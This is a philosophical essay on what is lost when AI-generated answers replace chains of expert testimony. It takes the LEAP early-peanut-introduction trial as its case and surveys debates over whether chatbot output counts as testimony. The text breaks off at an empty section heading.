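# What Is Lost When AI Answers Replace Chains of Expert Testimony

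## What a chain of expert testimony is and how an AI answer differs

Testimony is telling someone something, in speech or writing, so that they can believe it on the teller's word. Philosophers use the word for more than statements in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies it to any occasion on which one person tells another something. Most of what anyone knows about medicine, science or distant events comes from testimony. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other specialists.

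A chain of testimony is a series of people who pass a claim from whoever has the evidence to whoever ends up believing it. Claims seldom pass directly between the two. Typically, someone investigates, specialists check the work, an editor publishes it, other writers cite it, and a reader believes it. Few philosophers doubt that the reader's belief often counts as knowledge, but they disagree about why.

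An AI answer, by contrast, is a reply that a language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text, composes to a reader's question, with or without links to sources. Probably the most widely seen kind is the AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google places above its search results. In the May speech *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive said it had more than 2.5 billion monthly users (Pichai, 2026). By late October, the company's chatbot app, Gemini, had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These are company counts and may well include people who scroll past a summary, so surveys are a closer measure of actual reading. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 60% said they read AI summaries in search results, 42% said they used chatbots to search for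 information and 20% said they used them for medical advice.

### One medical finding and the people behind it

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised keeping peanut from children at risk of allergy until the age of three, according to EBSCO's *Consumption of Peanut Products During Infancy*, a digest of evidence for doctors. British guidelines from 1998 were similar. Medical bodies withdrew the advice in 2008, after studies had repeatedly failed to show that avoiding a food prevented allergy to it.

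In *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) tested the opposite idea. They had noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry, who usually start eating peanut snacks at about seven months. In their trial, LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), they randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months, all with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until the age of five. The eaters' weekly dose was about three teaspoons of peanut butter, using the household measure in *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*. Among the 530 assessed children whose skin had not reacted to peanut extract at the start, 13.7% of the avoiders and 1.9% of the eaters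 had a peanut allergy at five. Among the 98 who had started with a slight skin reaction, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%.

The trial team had the evidence at first hand. They examined the children, gave them peanut under observation, and knew which seven in the eating group had reacted at the first feeding. To check parents' reports of what the family ate, they also collected dust from the children's beds, and found a median of 91.1 micrograms of peanut per gram in the eaters' beds against 4.1 in the avoiders'. Anyone with a doubt knows whom to ask, because the team signed the report. An ethics committee and a safety board oversaw the work, and the datasets are on a public website.

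The report then went to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In peer review, an editor asks specialists, called referees, to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to print it. Referees read the manuscript and can demand more information, but they do not meet the patients. The editor knows who the referees are and what they objected to, but readers, as is usual in medicine, do not. Readers can write to the editor, though. Three months after publication, the journal printed a letter from three allergists about the trial, *Peanut consumption in infants at risk for peanut allergy* (Greenhawt, Chan and Fleischer, 2015).

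All three later sat on the panel that turned the result into advice. The US government's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases organised the panel, and *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Institute staff read 1,506 abstracts and kept 64 relevant publications, including 18 they judged highly relevant. The 26 panel members graded the evidence in those 18, and the institute posted a draft for 45 days and received 104 comments. The panel used "recommends" for advice it felt strongly about and "suggests" for the rest. It also split the advice by risk. Babies with severe eczema or egg allergy should start eating peanut at four to six months, and their doctors should strongly consider an allergy test first. Babies with milder eczema should start at around six months. Other families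 can decide when to start, once the child is ready for food containing peanut.

The panel knew the literature, and its members are named, so readers can question them. The panel was not wholly separate from the LEAP trial. The same institute had helped fund the trial, and Marshall Plaut is listed as an author on both the trial and the guideline.

A family doctor may never open the trial report. The doctor has the guideline, perhaps a digest such as EBSCO's (which graded LEAP as "mid-level" evidence), and the baby, whose skin the doctor can examine. A health journalist has less to go on and may begin with a press release. Benaroya Research Institute, which was involved in the trial, headlined its release *Early Consumption of Peanuts Prevents Peanut Allergy in High-Risk Infants* (2015), which at least kept the words "high-risk". The parent may know only that the doctor said to start peanut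 butter, but the parent can ask why, and the doctor can look it up.

Errors can enter the chain even when everyone in it is competent. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* (Ebere-Bank, Soyemi and Arcia-Diaz, 2026) reviews the evidence for pediatricians. It gives the absolute reduction in risk among infants without a skin reaction as 12.6 percentage points, but the trial report has 11.8 (13.7 minus 1.9). It also states that every child had a double-blind, placebo-controlled food test at age five. The trial team used that test only for children with some sign or history of allergy, and gave the others a single dose of peanut. Neither error changes the advice, and a reader can catch both in a few minutes because the review cites the trial report, which is free to read.

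### How a system produces an AI answer

Suppose the parent types "when can my baby have peanut butter?" into a chatbot or a search box instead.

The model behind the answer is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, software goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The parameters come to hold a great deal of information about the world, which Marchal and colleagues call parametric knowledge. In the peanut case, the training text probably included the trial report, the guideline, news stories, parents' forums and many old pages with the advice from 2000. The parameters blend all of it. They don't record which page contributed what, and they reflect the withdrawal of the old advice only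 to the extent that later text discusses it.

Developers then train the model further towards the kind of answer they want, with help from medical experts. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that hundreds of physicians helped to write realistic cases and scoring rubrics, and that physicians tested the product before release. Their work affects how the system tends to behave, but no physician reads the reply about this particular baby before the parent does.

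To compose an answer to a question q, the system picks one token after another, each time taking into account everything so far. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(x₁ … xₙ | q) = P(x₁ | q) × P(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The model produces this kind of answer from memory, without consulting a source, so nothing on the right-hand side is a document. The answer may still be right, and for a trial as famous as LEAP it very likely will be. It may also name the trial and the journal, but the model produces that reference from memory too.

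With retrieval, the system first turns the question into a search, fetches pages and gives the model passages from them, d, along with the question. Each factor in the product then becomes P(xₜ | q, d, x₁ … xₜ₋₁). The parameters are the same as before, so the passages influence the answer, but so does what the model learned in training. An answer that draws on the 2017 guideline can still include a phrase or a number from another source.

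*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes AI Overviews as the work of a custom Gemini model that runs alongside Google's ranking system and its database of facts. Links in the text are meant to let a reader trace every claim to a page. In the paper's test of 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, an overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries but 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google holds overviews back on some sensitive or dangerous topics and does not publish the criteria.

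AI systems add links to their answers at different stages. Some have the model write a source marker as it composes each sentence. Others finish the text and then look for pages that match it, so a link may sit beside a sentence that wasn't based on that page. In both cases the link is a separate output of the system and can be wrong even if the text is correct. Auditors have measured how often the links are wrong.

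With retrieval, the human chain is still there up to the fetched page, because the panel wrote and signed the guideline. The system adds one more retelling, often by merging several pages into a paragraph, and that retelling has no author in the ordinary sense. Unlike a printed leaflet, the chatbot lets the parent ask a follow-up question or mention the baby's eczema and get a reply that takes account of it. But that reply is also newly composed, and doesn't come from someone who remembers why the first was written as it was.

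### Seven safeguards

Seven features of the expert chain help keep errors out or remove them later. No chain has all seven in full.

- An answerable speaker: an identifiable person or body stands behind the claim, and others can question or blame them for it. Du Toit and colleagues put their names to the trial, and the panel to the guideline.
- Checking before publication: someone other than the author examines the claim before readers see it, and has the power to change or stop it.
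- Visible credentials: the reader can see what qualifies the speaker to talk about this subject, such as a post in a hospital allergy department.
- A traceable source: the reader can follow the claim back to the evidence, here from the doctor's advice to the guideline, the trial report and the data.
- Kept qualifications: the limits of a claim travel with it. The LEAP team turned away 76 infants whose skin reacted strongly to peanut, so the result is no reason to feed peanut to a baby who is probably allergic already.
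- Independent agreement: people with separate evidence come to the same conclusion. A different trial, PreventADALL, found less peanut allergy after early feeding in a general population, and that counts for more than ten news stories about LEAP.
- Correction: somebody notices an error, and the correction reaches the people who believed it. American parents waited 17 years for the advice of 2000 to turn into its opposite.

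### What the AI answer replaces

Comparing an AI answer's safeguards with those of the peanut chain at its best is fair only for readers who would otherwise have had that chain, and many would not. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, based on an October 2025 survey, found that 85% of US adults got health information at least sometimes from doctors and other providers. But 66% got it from people with a similar health problem, 60% from large health websites, 36% from social media and 22% from chatbots. Most people used three or more of the seven sources listed, and half found it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information was accurate.

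A chatbot does not always replace a doctor, either. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found in June that 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. These included learning more about a diagnosis a doctor had already given them (22% of adults) and deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). Cost is also a factor. HealthDay (2026) reported that 27% of recent users in a West Health-Gallup survey had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not. By OpenAI's own count, more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT every week, and most of them probably did not have a pediatrician available at the time. However, the surveys record habits and motives, which don't show what a given parent would have done on a given evening without the chatbot.

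A chain of expert testimony can also pass on poorly supported advice. The 2000 advice to avoid peanuts came from an accountable body with excellent credentials, but it was based only on expert opinion. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* lists that advice among the possible causes of the rise in peanut allergy. In 2001, a family with an Israeli grandmother probably got better advice from her than from the clinic.

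So the same AI answer can be a loss for one reader and a gain for another. A parent who would have called the pediatrician gives up an examination of the baby's skin and a named person to go back to. A parent who would have read a web page with no visible author or checker gives up very little and may gain a link to the guideline. A parent who would have followed a stranger's forum post may first learn about an allergy test from the AI answer.

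## Philosophical arguments on why an expert's word can give knowledge

A parent who starts feeding a baby peanut butter on a doctor's advice has not seen the trial data and probably could not judge them. If knowing something requires having the evidence for it, this parent does not know that early feeding helps prevent peanut allergy, and hardly anyone knows that smoking causes lung cancer. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can rationally believe such things without having the evidence themselves, and that philosophers need to change their idea of knowledge to allow for this.

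### Good reasons that are not evidence

Hardwig's argument concerns an expert, A, a layperson, B, and a claim, p, for which there is evidence.

1. A has looked into p and has evidence for it. B has none.
2. B has good reason to think that A made the kind of inquiry that p calls for.
3. B therefore has good reason to think that A has good reason to believe p.
4. So B has good reason to believe p.

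The last step is controversial because B may be unable to repeat the inquiry, judge its quality or even follow it. Hardwig, who had struggled with freshman calculus, believed relativity physics without being able to read the papers. He defends the step by arguing that people in any complex culture depend on others for a large share of their beliefs. If those beliefs were all irrational, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

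B's reasons support the claim that A knows the subject, but Hardwig denies that they are evidence for p itself, because the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. A sound chain of such appeals also has to end in someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a fact just by finding out who believes it. Millions of parents may now believe in early peanut feeding, but their belief adds nothing to what the LEAP team found.

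One objection to Hardwig is that an expert's opinion is itself evidence, and Goldman's *Experts* (2001) treats it as something that can raise or lower a listener's probability for a claim. Hardwig answers the objection with a case in which a second expert has evidence against p. A's evidence counts against that expert's evidence, but B's trust in A does not. Hardwig adds that the word "evidence" matters little as long as B's reasons depend on A's. The two positions are compatible, because A's word can make p more probable for B without adding to what anyone has found out about p.

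The chain can be longer. A patient (B) who wants to check a cardiologist (A) can ask another doctor (C), and then B has good reason to think that C has good reason to think that A has good reason to believe p. If B is a parent, C might be the family doctor and A the trial team. Hardwig points out that B still depends on others after asking C. B now relies on two people instead of one, though B has probably chosen a better expert.

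This goes against the old advice to think for oneself, which Hardwig traces to Kant. A layperson may raise a good objection, but only someone with A's training can tell whether it is good. B can still reasonably refuse to defer on the grounds that A is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to A's peers, who can test the arguments themselves. If the experts disagree and B cannot rank them, B should suspend judgement or admit to having no rational basis for choosing.

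The argument so far concerns rational belief, and knowledge may require more. Hardwig's test case is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years on equipment and improvements to the accelerator, and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. Five groups in different places then measured 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or no individual knows the result and only the community does. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader, but suggests the second may be easier to accept because it keeps the link between knowing and having evidence.

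Of the seven safeguards, Hardwig's argument depends most directly on visible credentials and a traceable source. Without credentials or some substitute, B has no reason to think that A made the inquiry. The chain also has to lead back to somebody's evidence, whether or not B follows it. B also depends on A's peers to check what B can't.

### How much reason the listener needs

Hardwig's second step requires B to have good reason to trust A, but B may know very little about A. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people properly believe reports only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces the right to believe testimony to perception, memory and inference. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version in which the listener needs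 positive reasons to think the report reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Elizabeth Fricker, a present-day defender of reductionism, holds that listeners need reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion, and should watch for signs of untrustworthiness. Reductionists argue that if positive reasons weren't required, anyone could justifiably believe a random blogger simply by having no reason to doubt the blog.

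The main objection is that hardly anyone has done enough checking. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book *Testimony* revived the debate, noticed that Hume's own evidence for the reliability of reports included things Hume had learned from other people. Young children have checked almost nothing, yet they seem to learn a great deal from their parents. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Van Cleve replies that he has personally confirmed thousands of statements, from the existence of the Grand Canyon to the presence of beer in the fridge. He thinks the proportion of checks that came out right is what counts, even if he has checked only a few of his beliefs. He accepts that small children's beliefs have only a practical justification. Fricker instead exempts children from the demand while they are still developing.

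Van Cleve's reply works better for claims about beer in the fridge than for medical claims. That people are highly reliable about what is in the fridge is weak evidence that they are reliable about infant allergy, and Fricker herself objects to treating testimony as a single category. For medical claims, the listener needs reasons that apply to the particular speaker. On this account, visible credentials are therefore essential, and a traceable source and independent agreement give further support to readers who can use them. But a parent knows what a medical degree is worth mostly from what other people have said, so even here it is hard to meet the demand for reasons that do not rest on testimony.

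Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought trust was part of human nature. He argued that if it came from experience, it would grow with age, but it is strongest in children and experience limits it. On this second account, listeners are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have a reason not to. Coady supports the account by arguing that someone who met a group of Martians could not work out what their words meant without assuming that they mostly spoke truly about their surroundings. Tyler Burge proposes an Acceptance Principle, which entitles a person to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. He argues that intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source, and that reason is a guide to truth.

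Neither argument fully establishes its conclusion. Peter Graham imagines honest people who understand one another perfectly but have such bad memories that most of their beliefs about things out of sight are false. Burge's reasoning would apply just as well in a world where speakers were usually wrong. Jennifer Lackey supports the charge of gullibility with an example in which an alien drops what looks like a diary, written in English, about events on its home planet. The finder has no reason to doubt the diary, but believing it would seem foolish.

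Defenders reply that a default right is easy to lose. Goldman gives the case of a driver resting with closed eyes who hears someone describe the passing cars. The driver may believe the descriptions, but not after looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson add that the listener must stay alert to such signs. Small children cannot do this well, and Goldberg argues that their parents do it for them by keeping bad information away or correcting it.

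An adult reading about an unfamiliar disease is in much the same position as the child. The reader can't spot the medical equivalent of a blindfold, and so depends on editors and referees to spot it. Default entitlement, the right to believe until some doubt turns up, therefore needs both checking before publication and correction afterward. It is worth little if nobody looks for grounds for doubt, or if the reader never hears of them.

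### Taking responsibility for what one says

Ordinary speakers take for granted that a person who tells you something has given you their word, and both of these accounts leave this out. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that telling gives a listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Exchange of Words*, a review of Moran's later book, illustrates the difference with beer. If you see me walk to the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, you have evidence that there is some in it. If I tell you there is beer in the fridge, I have also freely taken responsibility for the truth of what you come to believe. Philosophers call Moran's account the assurance view.

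In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) argues that to tell someone that p is to invite them to trust you about p. A listener who accepts may believe p without first assessing your reliability, and may later hold you responsible for giving a reason. Someone who merely overhears you may treat your remark as evidence, but can't hold you responsible in this way.

Hinchman shows that speakers care about this difference by describing how they avoid the responsibility. Stephen thinks his partner Anna was cruel to her mother. He knows that telling her so will start a row, so he muses aloud that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna still learns his opinion, but because he has not quite told her anything, she can't demand that he justify it. In another example, a speaker says that ancient authors discussed the Liar Paradox, then adds "don't take my word for it" and names a book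 to look in. On Hinchman's analysis, this speaker still asserts the claim but no longer personally guarantees it. The listener can now trace the claim to a source but can't hold the speaker answerable for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Moran also argues that if a claim turns out to be false, the person told may have a right to complain to the speaker. He thinks the assurance view explains this right and that an account based only on evidence cannot explain it.

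Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn secretly listens in. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging speakers. Only you received an assurance, but Evelyn's belief seems no worse than yours. Hinchman's paper provides the basis for a reply. Evelyn has to rely on her evidence about your friend, while you can simply trust your friend, and only you can demand that your friend back up the claim. This difference is real, but it does not make your belief any more likely to be true.

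*The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust*, a later paper on the assurance view, describes a more general dilemma. If a speaker's assurance were enough, unreliable people could create good reasons for belief just by offering it. If the speaker must also be reliable, the reliability alone seems to provide the reason, and the assurance adds nothing. Hinchman accepts that the speaker must be trustworthy. In his view, trust gives no right to believe someone who is untrustworthy on the subject, or whose untrustworthiness the listener should have noticed.

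With that concession, the assurance view explains what speakers and listeners owe each other more convincingly than how true beliefs arise. It requires a speaker who is answerable to the person told. The LEAP trial team addressed the readers of a medical journal, not a parent who hears the result from a family doctor, but the parent can hold the doctor to account for the advice. Each speaker in a long chain can therefore give a new assurance, and the parent needs the last one to come from somebody who will answer for it.

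### Reliable words and recognisable informants

All of these accounts seem to assume that speakers believe what they say. Lackey doubts that they must. She describes a creationist teacher, Stella, who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. Stella nevertheless teaches her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. Lackey concludes that the children know this although their teacher does not. On her view, what matters is the reliability of the speaker's statements, whatever the speaker believes.

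Robert Audi objects that the children are taking the word of someone who would deceive them if the job required it, which is a poor basis for knowledge. Others might say that the school board is the real speaker and Stella only passes on its lesson. Lackey answers that Stella's lessons are reliable, so she can properly assert them and the children can properly believe them. The disagreement is partly about how secure Stella's reliability is. If she would teach whatever the next board ordered, the children are right mostly because of the present board. But her private opinion matters much less if biologists must approve the curriculum.

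Lackey still requires something of listeners, as the alien diary shows. They need enough reason to trust the speaker that doing so is not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. Her example of Stella is also compatible with Hardwig's chain, because the chain runs through Stella to biologists who have the evidence. On Lackey's view, the essential safeguards are those that keep the words accurate: checking before publication, preserving qualifications and correcting errors. An answerable speaker is useful as a means to accuracy. Whether a machine's output could qualify is a separate dispute.

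A reliable speaker is no help to someone who can't identify that speaker as reliable. This point is central to Edward Craig's 1990 book *Knowledge and the State of Nature*. Craig imagined a very simple society and asked why its members would need a concept of knowledge. He answered that they need to pick out good informants, who are likely to be right on the question, willing to share the answer and recognisable as likely to be right. Goldman borrows Craig's term "indicator properties" for the signs by which an inquirer recognises such people.

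But many people know things without showing any such sign. An honest witness with a reputation for lying still knows what happened. Craig replies that the concept of knowledge starts from one person's immediate needs but broadens as people share information and plan for other occasions. The witness counts as knowing because someone better placed could recognise it. This saves the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose an informant today. The signs can also mislead. Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth) has written about the injustice of denying speakers the credit they deserve. On peanuts in 2001, the Israeli grandmother gave better advice than the clinic, despite the clinic's credentials. Visible credentials are essential on Craig's account, but they help people choose good informants only if they go to those who tend to be right.

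### Choosing between two experts

The problem is harder when two people with credentials contradict each other. The listener can't believe both, so default entitlement can't settle whom to believe. Goldman asks whether a novice can have good grounds for preferring one of them without becoming an expert. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He lists five sources of evidence that a novice could use to choose between them.

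- The experts' arguments. In a debate, one expert may rebut every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages a rebuttal. A novice can notice this without being able to judge the rebuttals.
- Agreement from other experts. Two scientists who reach the same view through separate experiments support each other. A guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes, add nothing.
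- Appraisals by people who can judge expertise. Degrees and professional accreditation belong here, since they record that established specialists found someone competent.
- Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
- Track records. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. In the same way, the owner of a broken air conditioner can tell whether the repair worked.

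Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. Once novices have confirmed that a few people are experts, they can extend some trust to those experts' students and to others the experts recommend. He presents the list partly as an answer to Hardwig, who in a later paper described a layperson's trust as blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for p can still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. Hardwig's 1985 argument already depends on B having such reasons, so the two are closer than this reply suggests. Goldman adds an account of where B might find them. He makes only modest claims for it, and accepts that a juror, for instance, has no chance to look up the records of rival expert witnesses.

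Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that using the five sources well already takes expertise. In a debate about climate change, a well-prepared industry spokesman can outperform a real climate scientist who isn't a skilled debater. Agreement counts only if the experts are sufficiently independent, but all scientists rely heavily on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. People who disagree about which experts to trust will probably also disagree about who is fit to appraise them. Each side of the climate dispute accuses the other of having financial motives. Credentials don't settle such disputes either, because climate change doubters have sometimes had excellent ones. Frederick Seitz, whom Levy names as an ally of theirs, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

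Even track records are harder to judge than they seem. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy also cites research on how the 2008 recession affected mortality. One study linked the recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and another linked it to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. But there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists cannot agree on what happened, a novice can hardly judge whether their predictions were right.

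Levy compares the novice who tries to settle such a dispute to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgement in someone else's field. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and a novice has even less knowledge to rely on. Levy does not deny that people use Goldman's criteria, or that the criteria filter out some bad advice. He argues that people use them to extend their existing trust to new speakers, and cannot use them to find out that this trust is misplaced.

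Levy's argument is persuasive for the disputes he has in mind, which have lasted for years and often have skilled and well-funded people on both sides, but it is less persuasive for everyday questions. A parent comparing a pediatrician with an anonymous forum post can learn a lot about whom to trust from credentials alone, at least if the parent already trusts the institutions that award them. But a parent who believes that drug companies control those institutions will see the same credentials as a reason for suspicion, and nothing on Goldman's list will easily change that parent's mind.

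## Philosophical arguments on whether an AI answer is testimony

When a pediatrician advises a parent to start a baby with mild eczema on peanut at around six months, the advice is testimony on any theory. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has told the parent anything when a chatbot produces the same words and, if no one has, what else could entitle the parent to believe them.

Most theories of testimony exclude machines. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, identifies three assumptions behind this exclusion: a testifier intends to pass something on, is responsible for its truth, and can take part in a relationship of trust. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated train announcements fake testimony. Even Jennifer Lackey, who gives most weight to the reliability of what is said, limits testimony to persons, though Freiman notes that Lackey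 uses the term to include non-human animals.

### Assertion without a speaker

To assert something is to state it as true. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) sets out a common argument that machines can't do this, because a sincere speaker must believe the claim and intend to communicate it, and chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, agrees that present-day models can't assert, but thinks this argument settles only a question about words. An opponent can accept the argument, call chatbot output "quasi-assertion", and add that people learn from it in the same way as they learn from assertion. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller made a similar point about airport loudspeakers. Travellers seem to get the same knowledge from an announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it.

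In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from the view, accepted by most writers on AI ethics, that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. They add the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting is a kind of action. Asserting a claim commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and behaving as if it were true. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to, and so can't really mean them. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine can't take on such commitments, so its output isn't testimony and justifies belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

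That conclusion seems too strong. Smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire, though nobody vouches for the smoke. If a parent knew that a chatbot's answers about infant feeding were nearly always right, a new answer would also be a reason for belief. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that this parent is relying on whoever tested the chatbot, and that the testers did assert something. But then the parent needs somebody to vouch only for the test results, not for each answer.

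Almotahari's own argument concerns cooperation and draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who treated conversation as a joint activity in which people try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

1. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for the listener. The speaker takes account of what the listener wants from the conversation, and acts accordingly.
2. In a joint activity, fairness requires people to return such respect.
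3. Nobody owes it to a language model. A person who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes the tab on a half-finished answer owes nothing.
4. So models do not have discursive respect for their users, and cannot be cooperative speakers.
5. When an assertion succeeds as it should, people pass on knowledge by cooperating. So models cannot make assertions.

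Some users feel they ought to be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog but know it isn't a dog. The third step is still open to doubt. Almotahari suggests that people owe models no respect because rudeness can't hurt a model, but a person whom rudeness couldn't hurt might still take great care to get an answer right. Almotahari also considers the objection that very accurate models could give people knowledge without any respect for them, and replies that they would then do so roughly as macaques do, by reliable signalling. So even if the argument shows that an AI answer isn't an assertion, the answer could still be a good source of knowledge.

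Another approach is to treat a person or organization as the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, point out that people can use AI systems to produce assertions by proxy. A hospital that writes the answers for a chatbot on its website is plausibly asserting them. A general chatbot's owner is harder to see as the speaker, because the owner has never seen the answer and may not hold any view on the question. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that people can't make sense of a conversation with a chatbot without attributing the claims to the chatbot itself. On that view, philosophers must either widen their notion of responsibility or deny that AI output is speech. Legal responsibility is separate, since a court could make a company pay for words that nobody asserted.

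### Neither testimony nor an instrument reading

Freiman thinks that even if an AI answer isn't testimony, it doesn't belong with the readings of instruments such as thermometers and fuel gauges. The fuel in a tank causes the gauge to show half full, and theories of instruments deal with whether the gauge is reliable and whether the driver has read it properly. These theories offer little help with sentences. A chatbot's sentences come from software and a large amount of other people's text, and they can be sexist or misleading in ways that a fuel gauge's reading cannot.

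Freiman rejects the view that an AI answer is the collective testimony of everyone whose writing went into the training data, because those people never intended to testify on the matter and because the view draws attention away from the engineers and companies who built the system. An AI answer isn't quite the testimony of an expert community either, because chatbot users deal with the output directly, whereas people who hear a hurricane forecast rely on meteorologists' judgement of their computer models. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs based on ordinary language produced by a non-human source.

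Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that Freiman's account of technology-based belief is only a rough sketch. Philosophers sort beliefs by source largely to work out when those beliefs are justified, and Freiman does not say when a technology-based belief is justified. The objection is fair, because learning that a belief about peanuts is technology-based does not help a parent decide whether to act on it.

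Iizuka prefers to ask how the reader takes the output. Someone who sees a clock at six seconds past 1:55 normally concludes that it is about five to two, and doesn't take the reading at face value. Readers can treat AI answers in the same way, and can also ignore the ones that look wrong. Iizuka gives a simple model of this filtering. Suppose a fraction a of the answers are true, and the reader judges any answer correctly, true or false, with probability b. The reader believes only the answers that pass. Then, by Bayes' theorem:

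P(true | believed) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If 60% of the answers are true and the reader judges 90% of them correctly, a belief that passes the filter is about 93% likely to be true. If the reader judges no better than a coin toss, the likelihood stays at 60%. A parent who knows nothing about allergies is roughly in that position, so filtering offers the least help to the people who most need an expert. Iizuka adds that nobody yet knew whether the filters people developed for human speakers would work on AI.

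### Make-believe

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) accepts a more radical premise, that chatbot output is literally meaningless. Mallory gives three common arguments for it: words refer to things only if the speaker stands in the right causal or social relations to them, speakers mean something only if they intend to communicate, and speakers follow a linguistic convention only if they could do otherwise. On the usual view, chatbots meet none of these conditions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) defends a version of the argument from intentions.

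Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that people who read chatbot output as meaningful were deluded. His secretary had watched him work for months on DOCTOR, a version of ELIZA that played a psychotherapist, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory doubts that she was deluded. If she had believed DOCTOR was a person, she would have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching the computer off at night. In Mallory's view, she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

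On Mallory's account, users play a game of make-believe in which the text on the screen is a prop, and they can learn about the real world from it. Telling someone that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot involves pretending that Italy is a boot, but the listener still learns where Crotone is. A pocket calculator has no intentions either, but people treat its marks as numerals and learn sums from it because the marks reliably correspond to the right answers.

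*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) disputes the premise. Ordinary users assume that chatbot sentences have their normal meanings, and developers who want a model to be honest must assume that its sentences can be true or false. The make-believe account also fits some users badly. A parent who reads an answer and then spoons out peanut butter does not seem to be pretending. Mallory can reply that the parent pretends only that someone is speaking, and uses the information outside the pretence.

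Mallory acknowledges that the account doesn't settle how far to believe a chatbot, which depends on its design and training data. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Ruyant and notes that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world. The parent can't use a theory of props to find out whether an answer is false about the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view also leaves open whether to believe the answer. They regard the output as meaningless but accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from it, so meaninglessness alone does not count against believing it.

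### Reliable statements without a believer

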